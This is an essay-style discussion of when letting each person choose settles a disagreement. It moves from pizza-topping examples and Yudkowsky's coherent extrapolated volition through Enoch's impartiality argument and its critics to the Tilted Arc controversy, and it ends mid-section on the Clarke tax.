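# Where the analogy between moral disagreement and differences in taste breaks down

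## When letting each person choose settles a disagreement

People who disagree about pizza toppings rarely need to settle the disagreement, because each can order what they like. Disagreements about morality, religion and politics can look similar, since people hold different views and argument often fails to bring them together. Letting everyone live by their own values works about as well for some of these conflicts as it does for pizza, but it does nothing to resolve others.

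Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), suggested that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and Fred would ask for that box if he knew, so in Yudkowsky's sense his volition is for box B. CEV extends this to everybody. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, and it would act where those wishes strongly agree. Yudkowsky meant it to be easier to block such an agreement than to create one. Where nobody can yet predict what humanity would decide, the AI should leave the options open.

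Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, uses pizza toppings as an example. Suppose the AI finds that people would agree that they don't want to be eaten by a paperclip maximizer (a hypothetical AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips), but that their pizza preferences would still vary widely. The AI should then protect people from the paperclip maximizer and let each person choose their own toppings.

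An AI should surely leave people's pizza toppings alone, but there are two possible reasons for this. People may disagree about toppings, which leaves the AI no shared view to act on, or they may agree that each person should pick their own. Only in the second case would the AI have a reason to step in if a bully started scraping the pineapple off other people's slices, because the bully would be violating a shared view about who chooses. The example raises the more general question of whether settling a conflict requires people to agree on values or only on who decides.

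A deference rule assigns a decision to someone, usually to each person for themselves, and leaves open which choice is best. Iceland's president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, defended one in 2017 after joking on a school visit that he was "fundamentally opposed" to pineapple on pizza, as Time reported. In a statement that the Taipei Times (2017) reprinted, he wrote that he was glad he had no power to forbid the topping and would not want to live in a country whose president could ban whatever he disliked. His opinion of pineapple had not changed, and he recommended seafood instead.

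### Who is mistaken and who decides

Philosophers of language have mostly asked whether either party to a dispute of taste is mistaken. Marques (2015), in *Disagreeing in context*, imagines two excellent cooks, Clarissa, who calls cow's tongue disgusting, and Jennifer, who calls it delicious. They seem to disagree, yet neither seems to be wrong, so such cases are called "faultless disagreement". Contextualists hold that each cook is making a claim about her own standard of taste. Both claims can then be true, but it becomes hard to find anything the two disagree about. Relativists hold that Jennifer denies what Clarissa asserts, and that its truth varies with the standard of taste. This preserves the disagreement but requires a less familiar notion of truth. Marques sides with the contextualists, and attributes the remaining sense of conflict to the human need to coordinate, which gives people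 an interest in having the same likes and dislikes. In moral disputes, by contrast, Eriksson observes that we tend to think at least one side is at fault.

Whether anyone in a disagreement is mistaken doesn't settle who should decide. Two friends sharing one pizza may disagree without either being mistaken, but they still have to order something. A person can also be plainly mistaken and still be entitled to choose. Yudkowsky accepts this between humans. He holds that once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the matter is closed, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of meddling. Marques notes, almost in passing, that Jennifer can eat the tongue and Clarissa can leave it, as long as neither cook forces her choice on the other. That holds whichever theory of "delicious" is correct.

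### A model of free choice

In a simple model with n people, an outcome is a list (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is what person i gets. Each person's satisfaction depends only on their own entry, so uᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) = vᵢ(xᵢ) for some function vᵢ, where uᵢ is person i's satisfaction with the whole list. Each entry can be chosen without changing the others, so every combination of entries is possible. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, describe a richer model, which they find in the economist Amartya Sen's work on rights. In that model, an outcome has features in each person's private domain and further features in the public domain. Holding the public features fixed gives the simple model.

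Now let everyone pick the entry they like best, and write aᵢ for person i's pick. For every person i and every possible outcome x,

uᵢ(a) = vᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(xᵢ) = uᵢ(x).

No other outcome is better for anybody. Here is a case with three people and three toppings. Each row gives one person's satisfaction on that person's own scale.

| | Pineapple | Mushroom | Olives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10 | 4 | 1 |
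| Tomas | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Ruth | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Each of the three can have any of three toppings, so there are 27 possible outcomes. Free choice gives Ines pineapple, Tomas mushroom and Ruth olives, for scores of 10, 7 and 6, the highest in each row. A single topping for everyone does worse. Mushroom would beat either rival in a majority vote, because Tomas and Ruth prefer it to pineapple while Ines and Tomas prefer it to olives, but it would leave Ines with 4 and Ruth with 3.

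Free choice gets this result without anyone having to agree about toppings or ask whether Ruth feels more strongly than Ines. Suppose the three had to share one topping and picked the one with the highest total. Mushroom would win with 14, against 12 each for pineapple and olives. But if Ruth's feelings are really ten times as strong as her row suggests, the totals become 30 for pineapple, 41 for mushroom and 66 for olives, so olives win. The shared choice depends on comparing different people's feelings, and Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, thought such comparisons have "no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). Someone who agrees with Arrow can still endorse separate pizzas, because Ruth orders olives whatever positive number her row is multiplied by.

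Economists usually ask for less than this. Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank it higher too. Free choice meets that standard easily here, since there is no outcome that even one person prefers to it. (Sen proved that the principle can collide with individual rights when people have preferences about each other's choices, but nobody in the table has any.)

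### What the result depends on

Letting each person choose settles a disagreement only if the options can be separated, each person's preferences concern only themselves, people agree on who the choosers are and what belongs to each, and everyone accepts the rule of deferring to each chooser about what belongs to them.

Letting each person choose works when one person's choice doesn't affect the options of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether a person sleeps on their left or right side. Pizza toppings come close to meeting this condition if there are enough ingredients for everyone, but not if two people each want the only tin of pineapple, or if everyone must share a single pizza with one topping. Arbital describes a similar case in which two people ask for juice and a helper can bring only one kind, so they can't each choose for themselves. It advises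 finding a juice that both would like or, failing that, one that the first likes and the second doesn't much mind, and flipping a coin to decide who wins.

A self-regarding preference is a preference about one's own life or consumption that does not depend on what others choose or get. John Stuart Mill applied the idea to conduct, and held that a person's independence is absolute over the part of it which "merely concerns himself". *Rights to Liberty in Purely Private Matters* (Riley, 2008) opens with this passage. The model must also assume that people's preferences are self-regarding, because Ruth may mind what Ines eats for lunch even if it does not affect Ruth.

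Ruth would then have an external preference, meaning one about what other people do, have or become. Suppose she loses 5 points for every other person at the table who eats pineapple. Free choice now gives Ines 10, Ruth 1 and the third person 7. Ruth can get back to 6 only if Ines eats something else, and Ines can get 10 only by eating pineapple, so no outcome gives everyone their best result any more. Perhaps the three should still follow the deference rule, but doing so now resolves a conflict in Ines's favour that didn't exist before.

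One reply is to leave out Ruth's 5 points. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for something like this. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he held that the right to equal consideration in the distribution of goods and opportunities protects people's preferences about what they themselves do or get. External preferences, which are about what other people do or get, should be ignored because including them amounts to double counting. If a friend also wants Ines to have pineapple, for example, Ines's choice of lunch would be counted twice. This may well be the right way to treat Ruth's complaint, but justifying it takes a moral argument that isn't in the table of numbers, and Ruth has to be persuaded by that argument.

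If pineapple gave Ruth a rash from across the table, her satisfaction would depend on Ines's order in the same formal way, even if she had no opinion about how Ines should eat. The order would have an external effect, which is a harm or benefit that one person's choice brings to others.

Some preferences about other people prevent free choice from reaching a settled result. Suppose there are only two toppings, Ines wants to eat something different from Tomas, and Tomas wants whatever Ines is having. If both have pineapple, Ines switches to mushroom and Tomas follows. Ines then goes back to pineapple, Tomas follows again, and they are where they started, each having changed only their own plate. In *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, Suzumura (2007) calls this kind of cycle a "critical loop" when it occurs among choices that people have a right to make. He credits Farrell and the philosopher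 Allan Gibbard with showing that, if a scheme of rights contains such a loop, no method of social choice can respect those rights for every possible set of preferences. Gibbard's solution was to let a person's choice be final only where they prefer their own option whatever the others do. Ines and Tomas do not meet this condition. Ruth does, since she wants olives no matter what Ines eats, but she is still unhappy. Gibbard's condition therefore prevents the cycle but does not restore the outcome in which everyone has what they most want.

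A world-directed value is even less like a taste in toppings. It concerns how the world should be, whether or not the person who holds it will experience the result. For example, someone may want a forest they will never visit to survive. The forest isn't part of anyone's entry in the list. It belongs to what Pattanaik and Xu call the public domain, so letting everyone at the table order for themselves doesn't settle whether it survives. A reader's comment on the Arbital page raises this point against the hope that a rich enough future would remove most conflict. The commenter grants that abundance helps people who want happy, normal lives, but adds that many people also care about what happens in the world at large.

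The model also starts with a fixed list of who gets to choose and which choice is whose. Suzumura gives each person a "protected sphere", a set of choices in which that person gets their way, and calls the collection of these spheres a rights-assignment. Someone has to draw up that assignment. Parents order for a three-year-old but usually not for a thirteen-year-old, and families differ on when the child starts choosing. If Tomas pays for all three pizzas, he may feel that paying entitles him to a say in the toppings. The three friends could quarrel about that even if they understood each other's tastes perfectly.

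Tomas can grant that Ruth's plate is hers without accepting the deference rule, because he may still think that her doctor should overrule her about the salt. If all preferences are self-regarding, nobody loses satisfaction by accepting the rule, because free choice already gives each person their favourite outcome. People with external preferences do give up some satisfaction when they accept it. If we take Jóhannesson at his word, he was in Ruth's position because he disliked what other people put on their pizza, yet he accepted the rule and said he was glad to be bound by it.

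Letting each person choose still requires agreement about whose lunch is whose and who gets to decide about it, even if people disagree about pineapple. People can fight over these questions as bitterly as over anything else, but agreement on them is sometimes easier to reach. Arbital gives the example of two scientists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept the other's number or a compromise between them, but both might accept experiment as the way to find out. Arbital adds that they will agree to this more readily while the answer is still unknown. Likewise, Ruth will find it easier to accept that everyone orders for themselves before she knows what Ines will order.

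## Tennis or the cinema: two people who must do one thing

Two people want to spend the afternoon together, but one would like to play tennis and the other has been looking forward to a film. If they wanted different pizzas, they could each order their own and eat at the same table, but they can't spend the afternoon together if one is on a tennis court and the other is in a cinema. The philosopher David Enoch discusses a conflict of this kind in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, assume that each would rather do either activity together than do anything alone.

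Here are some made-up numbers for Ines, who wants tennis, and Tomas, who wants the film.

| | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis together | 10 | 7 |
| Film together | 7 | 10 |
| Each alone | 2 | 2 |

Suppose they follow the rule that worked for pizza, and each picks an activity without regard to the other. Ines goes to the court, Tomas goes to the cinema, and they score 2 each, although both would have preferred either of the joint afternoons. The rule fails because their preferences are not self-regarding: how much Ines values tennis depends on whether Tomas comes. They need to agree on one activity, but the Pareto principle isn't enough to settle which. It rules out going separately (the bottom row) but doesn't rank the two joint afternoons.

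Enoch's answer is a moral principle he calls Impartiality. When a conflict comes down to people's mere preferences, they should step back from those preferences and look for an impartial, egalitarian solution. Standing one's ground, meaning insisting on one's own way, is then morally wrong. The two people could satisfy the principle by tossing a coin, or by playing tennis this week and seeing a film the next. With the numbers above, a fair coin gives each an expected score of 8.5, and taking turns gives each 17 over two afternoons. Sepielli, in a review also called *Taking Morality Seriously*, gives the example of two colleagues choosing between the restaurants Chili's and Applebee's after a conference, and adds that they could go to both.

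An impartial procedure, such as tossing a coin, settles a conflict without favouring anyone's preference. Like a deference rule, it leaves open whether tennis is better than the film, but a deference rule names someone to decide, whereas a coin toss lets neither Ines nor Tomas decide. *On Standing One's Ground* (Sinclair, 2014) gives Enoch's reason for the principle, which is that if Ines insists on tennis, she treats her preference as more important just because it is hers, and Tomas could do the same with his.

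### The argument about moral conflict

Enoch thinks that people should not settle other conflicts by flipping a coin. For example, two people may disagree about the shortest route to a place when only one of them knows the roads. Björnsson and Francén Olinder make the same point with the example of a bomb in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*. If Ines rightly believes that cutting the red wire will defuse the bomb, and Tomas wrongly believes that they should cut the blue one, she may insist on the red wire and perhaps ought to.

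In Enoch's moral example, two people must agree on what to do, and one of the options will hurt dogs. One person sees nothing wrong with causing dogs serious pain, and the other thinks it is wrong. In Sepielli's version, the two have found a stray dog, and one wants to look for its owner while the other wants to torture it. Hardly anyone would say that the person who wants to find the owner should offer to settle the disagreement by flipping a coin.

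Sinclair points out that Enoch attaches two conditions to this judgement. The disagreement alone must not undermine the person's justification for their view, and standing their ground must not have seriously problematic consequences. The argument therefore does not cover someone who would start a war by refusing to compromise.

From the contrast between tennis and the dog, Enoch argues against the view that moral judgements merely report preferences. Mancuso (2017), in *Enoch's "Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought" Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality*, sets out the argument in seven steps, which reduce to six:

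1. Suppose that moral judgements report simple preferences, on a par with preferring tennis to a film.
2. Then a moral conflict is just a conflict of preferences.
3. Conflicts of preference call for an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground in them.
4. So moral conflicts call for an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground in them too.
5. But in some moral conflicts, such as the one about the dog, a person may stand their ground.
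6. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Enoch calls the view in step 1 "Caricaturized Subjectivism", and the course handout *Robust realism* (2026) notes that he concedes nobody holds it. He wants the argument to apply to two kinds of theory that are more careful. According to response-dependence theories, what is right or wrong depends in some way on how people respond to things. Expressivists hold that someone who calls cruelty wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than stating a belief.

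Defenders of these theories can reply that moral attitudes are special, so step 2 doesn't apply to them. Enoch grants that they can say this, but objects that their only reason for saying it is that it gives the right answer about the dog, whereas someone who believes in objective moral truth can explain that answer by saying that one of the two people is wrong. Mancuso observes that Enoch is now comparing explanations rather than deriving a contradiction. Enoch gives the better explanation more "plausibility points".

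An opponent might also reject step 5. According to the handout, a determined anti-realist could revise their moral commitments to fit their theory, which would mean being willing to toss a coin over the dog. Faraci (2012), in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, adds that error theorists can't accept the argument either. They think moral discourse assumes moral facts that don't exist, so they have to reject a premise that is itself a moral claim.

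Who was mistaken and who should decide were separate questions for the two cooks. Enoch's argument connects them. If he is right, a person may refuse to toss a coin over the dog because there is a truth about how to treat dogs and the other person is wrong about it.

### Which conflicts call for a coin

Manne and Sobel doubt that conflicts of preference call for compromise in general. If Ines wants Brussels sprouts for dinner and Tomas wants her to eat dog food, she is under no pressure to mix a little dog food in with the sprouts. If she has two watches and wants to keep both, and he has none and wants both, she doesn't owe him one. Splitting the difference in these cases would be absurd, even though it would favour neither of them.

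The conditions for free choice explain why. Ines's dinner is hers to choose, and Tomas's preference about it is external, so a deference rule already covers the sprouts. Ines and Tomas also know who owns the watches, and a coin toss would reopen that question. If they had found both watches in the street and couldn't trace the owner, taking one each would seem sensible. People seem to need an impartial procedure for the choices that remain after they have agreed which choices belong to whom.

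Enoch can deal with such cases in two ways. He can limit his principle to conflicts in which the parties have decisive reason to act together or, as he put it in discussion, in which "coordination is held fixed". Or he can say that every conflict of preference creates some pressure towards impartiality, though stronger moral considerations often hide it. He told Manne and Sobel that the second is closer to his view.

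They test the second option with the night sky. Suppose Ines would like there to be more stars and Tomas likes the sky as it is. It is hard to believe that either is under any pressure to become indifferent between the two skies. The same goes for a lacrosse match in which one person wants Syracuse to win and the other wants Cornell to. A defender of Enoch might say that Ines and Tomas have nothing to decide about the stars, and so nothing to be impartial about. That seems right, but it means taking the first option, which applies the principle only where people have to act together.

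Manne and Sobel agree that compromise is usually appropriate in those cases. They suspect, however, that the need to act together is doing the work, and that it makes little difference that the conflict is one of preference. If Ines insists on tennis, Tomas may give in or may go to the cinema without her. Call the probability that he gives in p. Her expected score from insisting is

10p + 2(1 − p) = 8p + 2,

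which beats the 8.5 she expects from a coin only if p is greater than about 0.81. Unless she is fairly sure of him, insisting is a bad bet. She would then have a reason to accept the coin even if she didn't think that his wishes mattered as much as hers. Manne and Sobel add that it might also be immoral to gamble with an afternoon that both of them want.

Enoch tries to remove the risk by imagining that one person can dictate what the two will do, which makes p equal to 1. Manne and Sobel reply that dictating to a friend is objectionable in its own right, because people generally ought not to control what others may permissibly do. Insisting can also damage a friendship, so in the book Enoch imagines a partner forgetful enough not to remember the insistence. Manne and Sobel answer that taking advantage of a friend's poor memory isn't nice either.

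Manne and Sobel have a point that the principle is hard to isolate, but their replies are less damaging than they look. When Ines dictates the afternoon, or exploits the fact that Tomas will have forgotten by Tuesday, the natural complaint is that she is acting as if only her wishes mattered. That is very close to what Enoch's principle condemns, so Manne and Sobel may have described the same wrong differently.

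Manne and Sobel's rescue case is harder to answer, because the people in it disagree morally and also need to coordinate. Two people agree that saving a child matters most, and they can do it only by deciding together how. Each thinks a different kind of rescue would be slightly better morally, though not because it is more likely to work. They have argued about it, and neither has persuaded the other. Manne and Sobel think the two should obviously compromise by tossing a coin or something similar.

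The example does not imply that moral truth depends on preferences. There may be a fact about which rescue is better, and one of the two people may even know it. That person should still accept a coin toss if otherwise nobody would save the child. So it can be wrong to insist on the right answer even when the other person is mistaken.

Enoch could exclude this rescue under his own conditions, since a deadlock would be disastrous. He can also accept the verdict, because step 5 requires only that people may stand their ground in some moral conflicts. According to Mancuso, *In defense of Taking Morality Seriously* (Enoch 2014), a reply to Manne and Sobel among others, holds that the contrast between preferences and facts still needs explaining even if it "survives only in a small class of cases". This is a good answer to the caricature, because one conflict about a dog is enough to refute the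 claim that every moral conflict is like the one about tennis.

It works less well against the more careful theories, where the question is which side explains more. Mancuso worries that the more complications a philosopher must set aside before a pattern appears, the greater the risk of describing the pattern to suit the explanation. Enoch admits in a footnote that the messiness reduces the objectivist's advantage somewhat. Mancuso also cites two examples from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood. A member of a committee awarding an art prize may hold out against colleagues whose judgement is defective enough, although many people would call that a dispute of taste. People who disagree about banning fox hunting and have no hope of persuading each other should accept a democratic procedure, even if they all know that it may well produce the morally worse result.

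Manne and Sobel also think Enoch has compared unequal cases. In his factual examples, one person is right and has better grounds than the other, but he doesn't ask how well founded the preferences are in the tennis example. Suppose Ines has played for years and knows she would love the afternoon, while Tomas chose the film from its poster and would walk out after twenty minutes. Tomas is rather like Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for the wrong box because he doesn't know where the diamond is. Manne and Sobel think Ines has less reason to be impartial between a well-informed desire and a badly informed one.

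Enoch answered in conversation that if one person's belief is true, an opposing belief must be false, whereas Ines's knowing what she really wants doesn't make Tomas's preference any worse. His critics accept this, but reply that his factual cases also depend on one person being *better* justified than the other, and that preferences can also be better or worse informed.

### What is at stake, and for whom

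Manne and Sobel propose instead that a person may generally stand their ground when it is particularly important that they get their way, whatever the kind of disagreement. To test this principle against Enoch's, they keep the stakes roughly equal and change only whether the conflict is moral. The table gives their verdicts on four cases.

| | Conflict of preference | Moral conflict |
|---|---|---|
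| Less important | Tennis or a film: compromise | Volunteering for a film society or teaching tennis: compromise |
| More important | Jill finds shrimp disgusting: she may insist | Jill thinks eating shrimp is wrong: she may insist |

In the volunteering case, two friends will spend the afternoon helping others. One thinks it morally better to help amateur film-makers, and the other thinks it morally better to give tennis lessons to troubled young people. They don't disagree about which organisation needs more help or which afternoon would be more fun. Manne and Sobel find it just as unreasonable to stand one's ground here as in Enoch's original case, although the disagreement is now a moral one.

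Manne and Sobel imagine a married couple, Jack and Jill, whose shared evening meals have so far been vegetarian. Jack wants to add shrimp because he finds it delicious. In one version, Jill thinks eating shrimp is permissible but finds it disgusting. In the other, she likes the taste but thinks eating shrimp is wrong. Her preference is as strong as Jack's in both versions, and Manne and Sobel think that in both she may insist on leaving shrimp out, but he may not insist on adding it. They also imagine someone who agrees with his friend that torturing a dog is seriously wrong, and wants to spend the afternoon doing it for that reason. The two have no moral disagreement, but the friend still shouldn't toss a coin to decide how they spend the afternoon.

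Enoch objects that Manne and Sobel's principle gives the wrong result when the only two physicians in a town are both grieving and neither wants to work. Time off matters a great deal to each of them, yet they ought to compromise. Manne and Sobel reply that it is even more important for somebody to cover the shifts, and that if the two were hospital clowns, both might be entitled to stay at home.

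The four cases show that a moral disagreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for refusing to compromise. But "important" means two different things in them. The dog has an enormous amount to lose. Jill doesn't, at least when she merely finds shrimp disgusting, and Manne and Sobel explain her case by saying that a veto over what one eats matters more than being able to eat anything one likes. They compare it with sex, where a refusal takes precedence however strongly the other person feels. Both are deference rules, which give the decision to the person whose body it is, so nobody has to weigh disgust against appetite.

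Sinclair uses importance to defend expressivism. He describes a "serious negotiating concern", an attitude that a person endorses on reflection, resists changing, treats as very important and hopes to bring others to share. An environmentalist's concern for wilderness is one example. Plausibly, a person with such a concern doesn't have to let a coin toss settle the matter merely because somebody else disagrees. If moral attitudes are often like this, the expressivist can explain, without appealing to objective moral truth, why they differ from a wish to play tennis.

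Sinclair illustrates this with two nations that both claim an island in the river between them. The island is central to each nation's story about itself, and he stipulates that there is no fact about which has the better claim. He thinks both may refuse an impartial procedure. Refusing may even help, since it gives them time to find something better, such as changing international law to allow joint sovereignty.

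This explains why the dog's defender may stand their ground, but Sinclair says that in the dispute about animal pain it can be permissible for both sides to do so. Many people who share Enoch's intuition probably thought that only the defender may. And if both may insist, they still have no decision. Sinclair hopes that a delay might turn up an experiment that causes no pain. His account, like Enoch's, sets aside disputes in which holding out would have seriously bad consequences, including many that people most need to settle.

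Björnsson and Francén Olinder explain the contrast by suggesting that people who judge an action right are judging that it takes proper account of everybody's interests and wishes. Ines doesn't take proper account of Tomas if she insists on tennis merely because she prefers it. But somebody who thinks it wrong to hurt the dogs has already considered the interests on each side and reached a view about what they require. Tossing a coin between that view and its opposite would mean setting aside a conclusion they reached by considering everyone.

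They think expressivists can accept this too. Perhaps moral attitudes help people cooperate, partly by guiding them when their preferences clash. People with such attitudes would tend to favour compromise when they disagree about whether to play tennis, because cooperation goes better when nobody simply insists. They would also resist treating their moral attitudes as one more preference in the clash. Mancuso takes this to answer Enoch's charge that his opponents have no reason to call moral attitudes special. She adds that Enoch also has something to explain, because he thinks moral facts are causally inert and quite unlike natural facts. People may have rather different reasons for standing their ground about a road and about a dog.

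Sepielli keeps the demand for impartiality but argues that it covers the stray dog as well as the two people arguing about it. The dog is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. One person has a weak interest in torturing it and the other has an equally weak interest in finding its owner, but the dog has a very strong interest in not being tortured. A coin toss would ignore that interest, so the impartial thing to do is to insist on finding the owner.

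In a footnote, Enoch replied to a similar suggestion by the philosopher Stephen Finlay. If all preferences are weighed, the torturer's wish counts as a reason for torture that other reasons outweigh, but Enoch thinks it is no reason at all. Sepielli answers that everyone can matter without all of their preferences mattering. Philosophers often give little or no weight to what they call "offensive tastes", and a taste for torture is surely one of them. Dworkin's proposal to ignore external preferences similarly removes some preferences before counting the rest. In both cases the removal needs a moral argument, which may not convince the person whose preference is left out.

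Someone might object that the dog isn't a party to the conflict because it takes no part in the argument. Sepielli doubts that this matters. If one of the two colleagues has passed out in the back seat, the driver should still consider that colleague's preference for Applebee's. I think this is the most useful of the replies for deciding when to toss a coin. A coin is fair only between the people whose options are on its two sides. Ines and Tomas are the only ones affected by their afternoon, so the toss leaves nobody out. Before tossing a coin in any other conflict, people have to agree on who else has a stake, just as they had to agree on who the choosers were before letting everyone order their own pizza.

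### How people sort disputes

Enoch's argument also relies on how moral disagreement seems to the people having it. Mancuso lists this among his assumptions and notes that other philosophers dispute it. Psychologists have tested it by asking people how they view disagreements about facts, morals and tastes.

In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked participants whether statements about science, ethics, social conventions and taste were true, false or a matter of opinion. They then told participants that somebody else disagreed, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. They counted a participant as treating a statement as objective if the participant called it true or false and said the other person was mistaken.

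On average, people treated ethical statements as much more objective than conventions or tastes and almost as objective as scientific facts, which fits Enoch's picture. But participants were much more willing to call the other person mistaken about robbery or racial discrimination than about abortion or assisted death. A second experiment indicated that strength of opinion did not fully explain this difference. So people treat some moral disagreements, including some of the most bitter, more like matters of opinion than others.

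Goodwin and Darley asked who was mistaken, which doesn't show how people treat those who disagree with them. Jennifer Wright, Jerry Cullum and Nicholas Schwab (2008) studied this in *The Cognitive and Affective Dimensions of Moral Conviction*. They let participants decide which issues were moral, and measured tolerance through attitudes and behaviour. People were less tolerant of someone who disagreed with them about an issue they had classed as moral than about one they had classed as a personal matter.

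Later researchers have questioned whether the studies of objectivity measure what they seem to. A participant who says that neither person need be mistaken about abortion may think there is no objective truth about it, but they may also be imagining that the other person has a different pregnancy in mind, or just be reluctant to call a stranger wrong. Lance Bush and David Moss (2020) argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* that most participants don't interpret such questions as researchers intend, and that the existing methods are therefore unreliable.

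Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright (2020) designed new measures with such worries in mind. In the main study of their *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends on both their own moral beliefs and those that prevail in their culture. Enoch's argument would lead one to expect nearly the opposite, although Bush and Moss's doubts about what participants understand may apply here too.

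This problem affects the result on tolerance less, because participants didn't need a theory of moral truth to say which issues they saw as moral. The result also suggests why people can disagree about whether to compromise before they discuss the issue itself. If Jack thinks eating shrimp is a matter of taste and Jill thinks it's a moral issue, he might offer to toss a coin to decide what to have for dinner, and she might find the offer itself offensive.

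## Tilted Arc: a dispute of taste over one public square

A coin toss suits Ines and Tomas because nobody else has a stake in their afternoon. In July 1981 the US government put up Richard Serra's sculpture *Tilted Arc*, a steel wall, in Federal Plaza, a square in lower Manhattan. About 10,000 federal employees worked in the building beside the square, and people argued about the sculpture for the next eight years.

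The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the federal government's buildings, had commissioned the work in 1979 for $175,000. Its Art-in-Architecture programme sets aside half of one per cent of a federal building's construction cost for works by living American artists. Serra, already well known for large abstract works in steel, designed an unbroken curve 120 feet long and 12 feet high that cut the plaza in two. People had to walk around it, as he intended. PBS's *Richard Serra's Tilted Arc* quotes him as wanting the viewer to become "aware of himself and of his movement through the plaza".

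By September about 1,300 local federal employees had signed a petition to have the sculpture removed, according to *Serra v. US General Services Admin* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1987). GSA replied at first that people needed time to get used to it, but three years later many still hadn't. Edward Re, chief judge of the court next door, wrote to the agency about "a once beautiful plaza rendered useless by an ugly rusted steel wall".

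In March 1985 William Diamond, the agency's regional administrator, held a three-day public hearing. PBS reports that 122 people spoke for keeping the sculpture and 58 for removing it. Tate's *Lost Art* gives the same figures, but the court rulings give other totals for the number of speakers, one as low as 68. Diamond chaired a panel of five, which voted 4–1 for removal. According to Serra, Diamond had chosen the panel's members himself.

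That May, Dwight Ink, GSA's acting head, decided that the agency should move the sculpture to another site but not destroy it. Serra answered that moving it would destroy it, because he had made it only for that plaza. He sued in December 1986, lost in 1987 and lost his appeal in 1988. On the night of 15 March 1989, federal workers cut *Tilted Arc* into three pieces and took it away. Nobody has exhibited it since, in keeping with Serra's wishes.

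Much of the quarrel was about taste. Serra spoke of the steel's "golden amber patina" and his critics called it "rust", as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted in *Serra v. U.S. General Services Admin* (1988). Some complaints raised questions of fact, such as whether the wall attracted rats or could help a terrorist direct a bomb blast. The complaint that it blocked the plaza was partly factual too, but whether open space for lunches and concerts is better than a sculpture people must walk around depends on what they enjoy. Hardly anyone called the wall itself immoral, but some of its defenders objected to its removal on moral grounds. Time's *The Trials Of Tilted Arc* describes speakers at the hearing who compared the removal to Hitler's book burning.

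### Why separate choice fails

A public good is something that everyone in a group gets at the same level, so no member can choose a different amount or kind. Economists usually define it by two properties: one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can practically be shut out. A lawyer who stopped to admire *Tilted Arc* didn't use any of it up, and a clerk who hated it couldn't have it removed for herself alone. "Good" is a technical term here and covers things that some people don't want, as Judge Re didn't want the sculpture. A pizza with a single topping is only partly like this, because everyone gets the same kind but each slice can feed only one person.

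In the model of free choice, an outcome was a list (x₁, …, xₙ) of what each person gets, and every combination was possible. If five people could each choose a plaza with or without the sculpture, there would be 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A public good adds the condition

x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = x₄ = x₅,

which leaves two. Whenever the five disagree, the list that would give each of them their favourite is one of the 30 that have gone.

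The deference rule fails even if all five care only about their own walk to work.

If a city has many squares, it can put a Serra in one and flower beds in another, and people can eat lunch in whichever they prefer. But that doesn't help someone whose office is at 26 Federal Plaza. Taking turns, which would work for tennis and the cinema, would also have been awkward. PBS cites estimates of $35,000 to dismantle the sculpture and $50,000 more to put it up elsewhere, and Serra thought it wouldn't be worth bringing back once it had been moved.

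### Counting heads or adding up values

Suppose five people use the plaza, and each can put a dollar value on keeping or removing the sculpture. Ines would pay up to $60 to keep it, and Ruth would pay up to $40 to have it removed.

| | Value of keeping the sculpture |
|---|---|
| Ines | +$60 |
| Tomas | +$50 |
| Ruth | −$40 |
| Omar | −$30 |
| Lena | −$20 |
| Total | +$20 |

A majority vote removes the sculpture by three to two. Adding up the values keeps it, because the total is positive. The vote gives Lena's mild dislike the same weight as Ines's strong liking, whereas the sum gives Ines's liking three times the weight of Lena's dislike.

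There is a good argument for going by the sum if the winners compensate the losers. Ines and Tomas could pay the other three the full $90 that the sculpture costs them and still be $20 better off between them, so nobody would be worse off than if the sculpture were removed. Without those payments, three people lose so that two can gain, and the case for keeping the sculpture has to rest on the claim that the gains matter more than the losses.

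The hearing did neither kind of counting properly. Speaking in public takes more effort than signing a form in a lobby, so the 122 speakers may have cared more than the average petitioner, but many came from the art world and may rarely have crossed the plaza. Diamond reported more than 4,500 letters and petitions for relocation. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recorded 9,191 from both sides, so if the two figures cover the same documents, about half came from the sculpture's opponents. The local community board, which represented more than 250,000 residents, unanimously supported relocation.

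Smarthistory's *A different public art* asks who the sculpture's audience was: the 180 people at the hearing, the 10,000 who worked there, all New Yorkers or all Americans. The answer can decide the result. If the group also includes 30 admirers from across the city who would each pay a dollar to keep the sculpture, the total rises to $50 and the vote becomes 32 to 3 in favour. So people have to agree on who belongs to the group before they can add up what each person would pay or count votes.

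### The Clarke tax

Another problem with adding up values is that people can lie. If GSA asked the five users for their figures, Ruth could say −$500 and get her way. The economist Edward Clarke proposed a remedy in 1971. Everyone reports a value, and the sculpture stays if the total is positive. The organisers then work out, for each person, what the result would have been without that person's report. Anyone whose report changes the result pays a tax equal to the loss that change causes the others.

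| | Total of the other four | Result without this person | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
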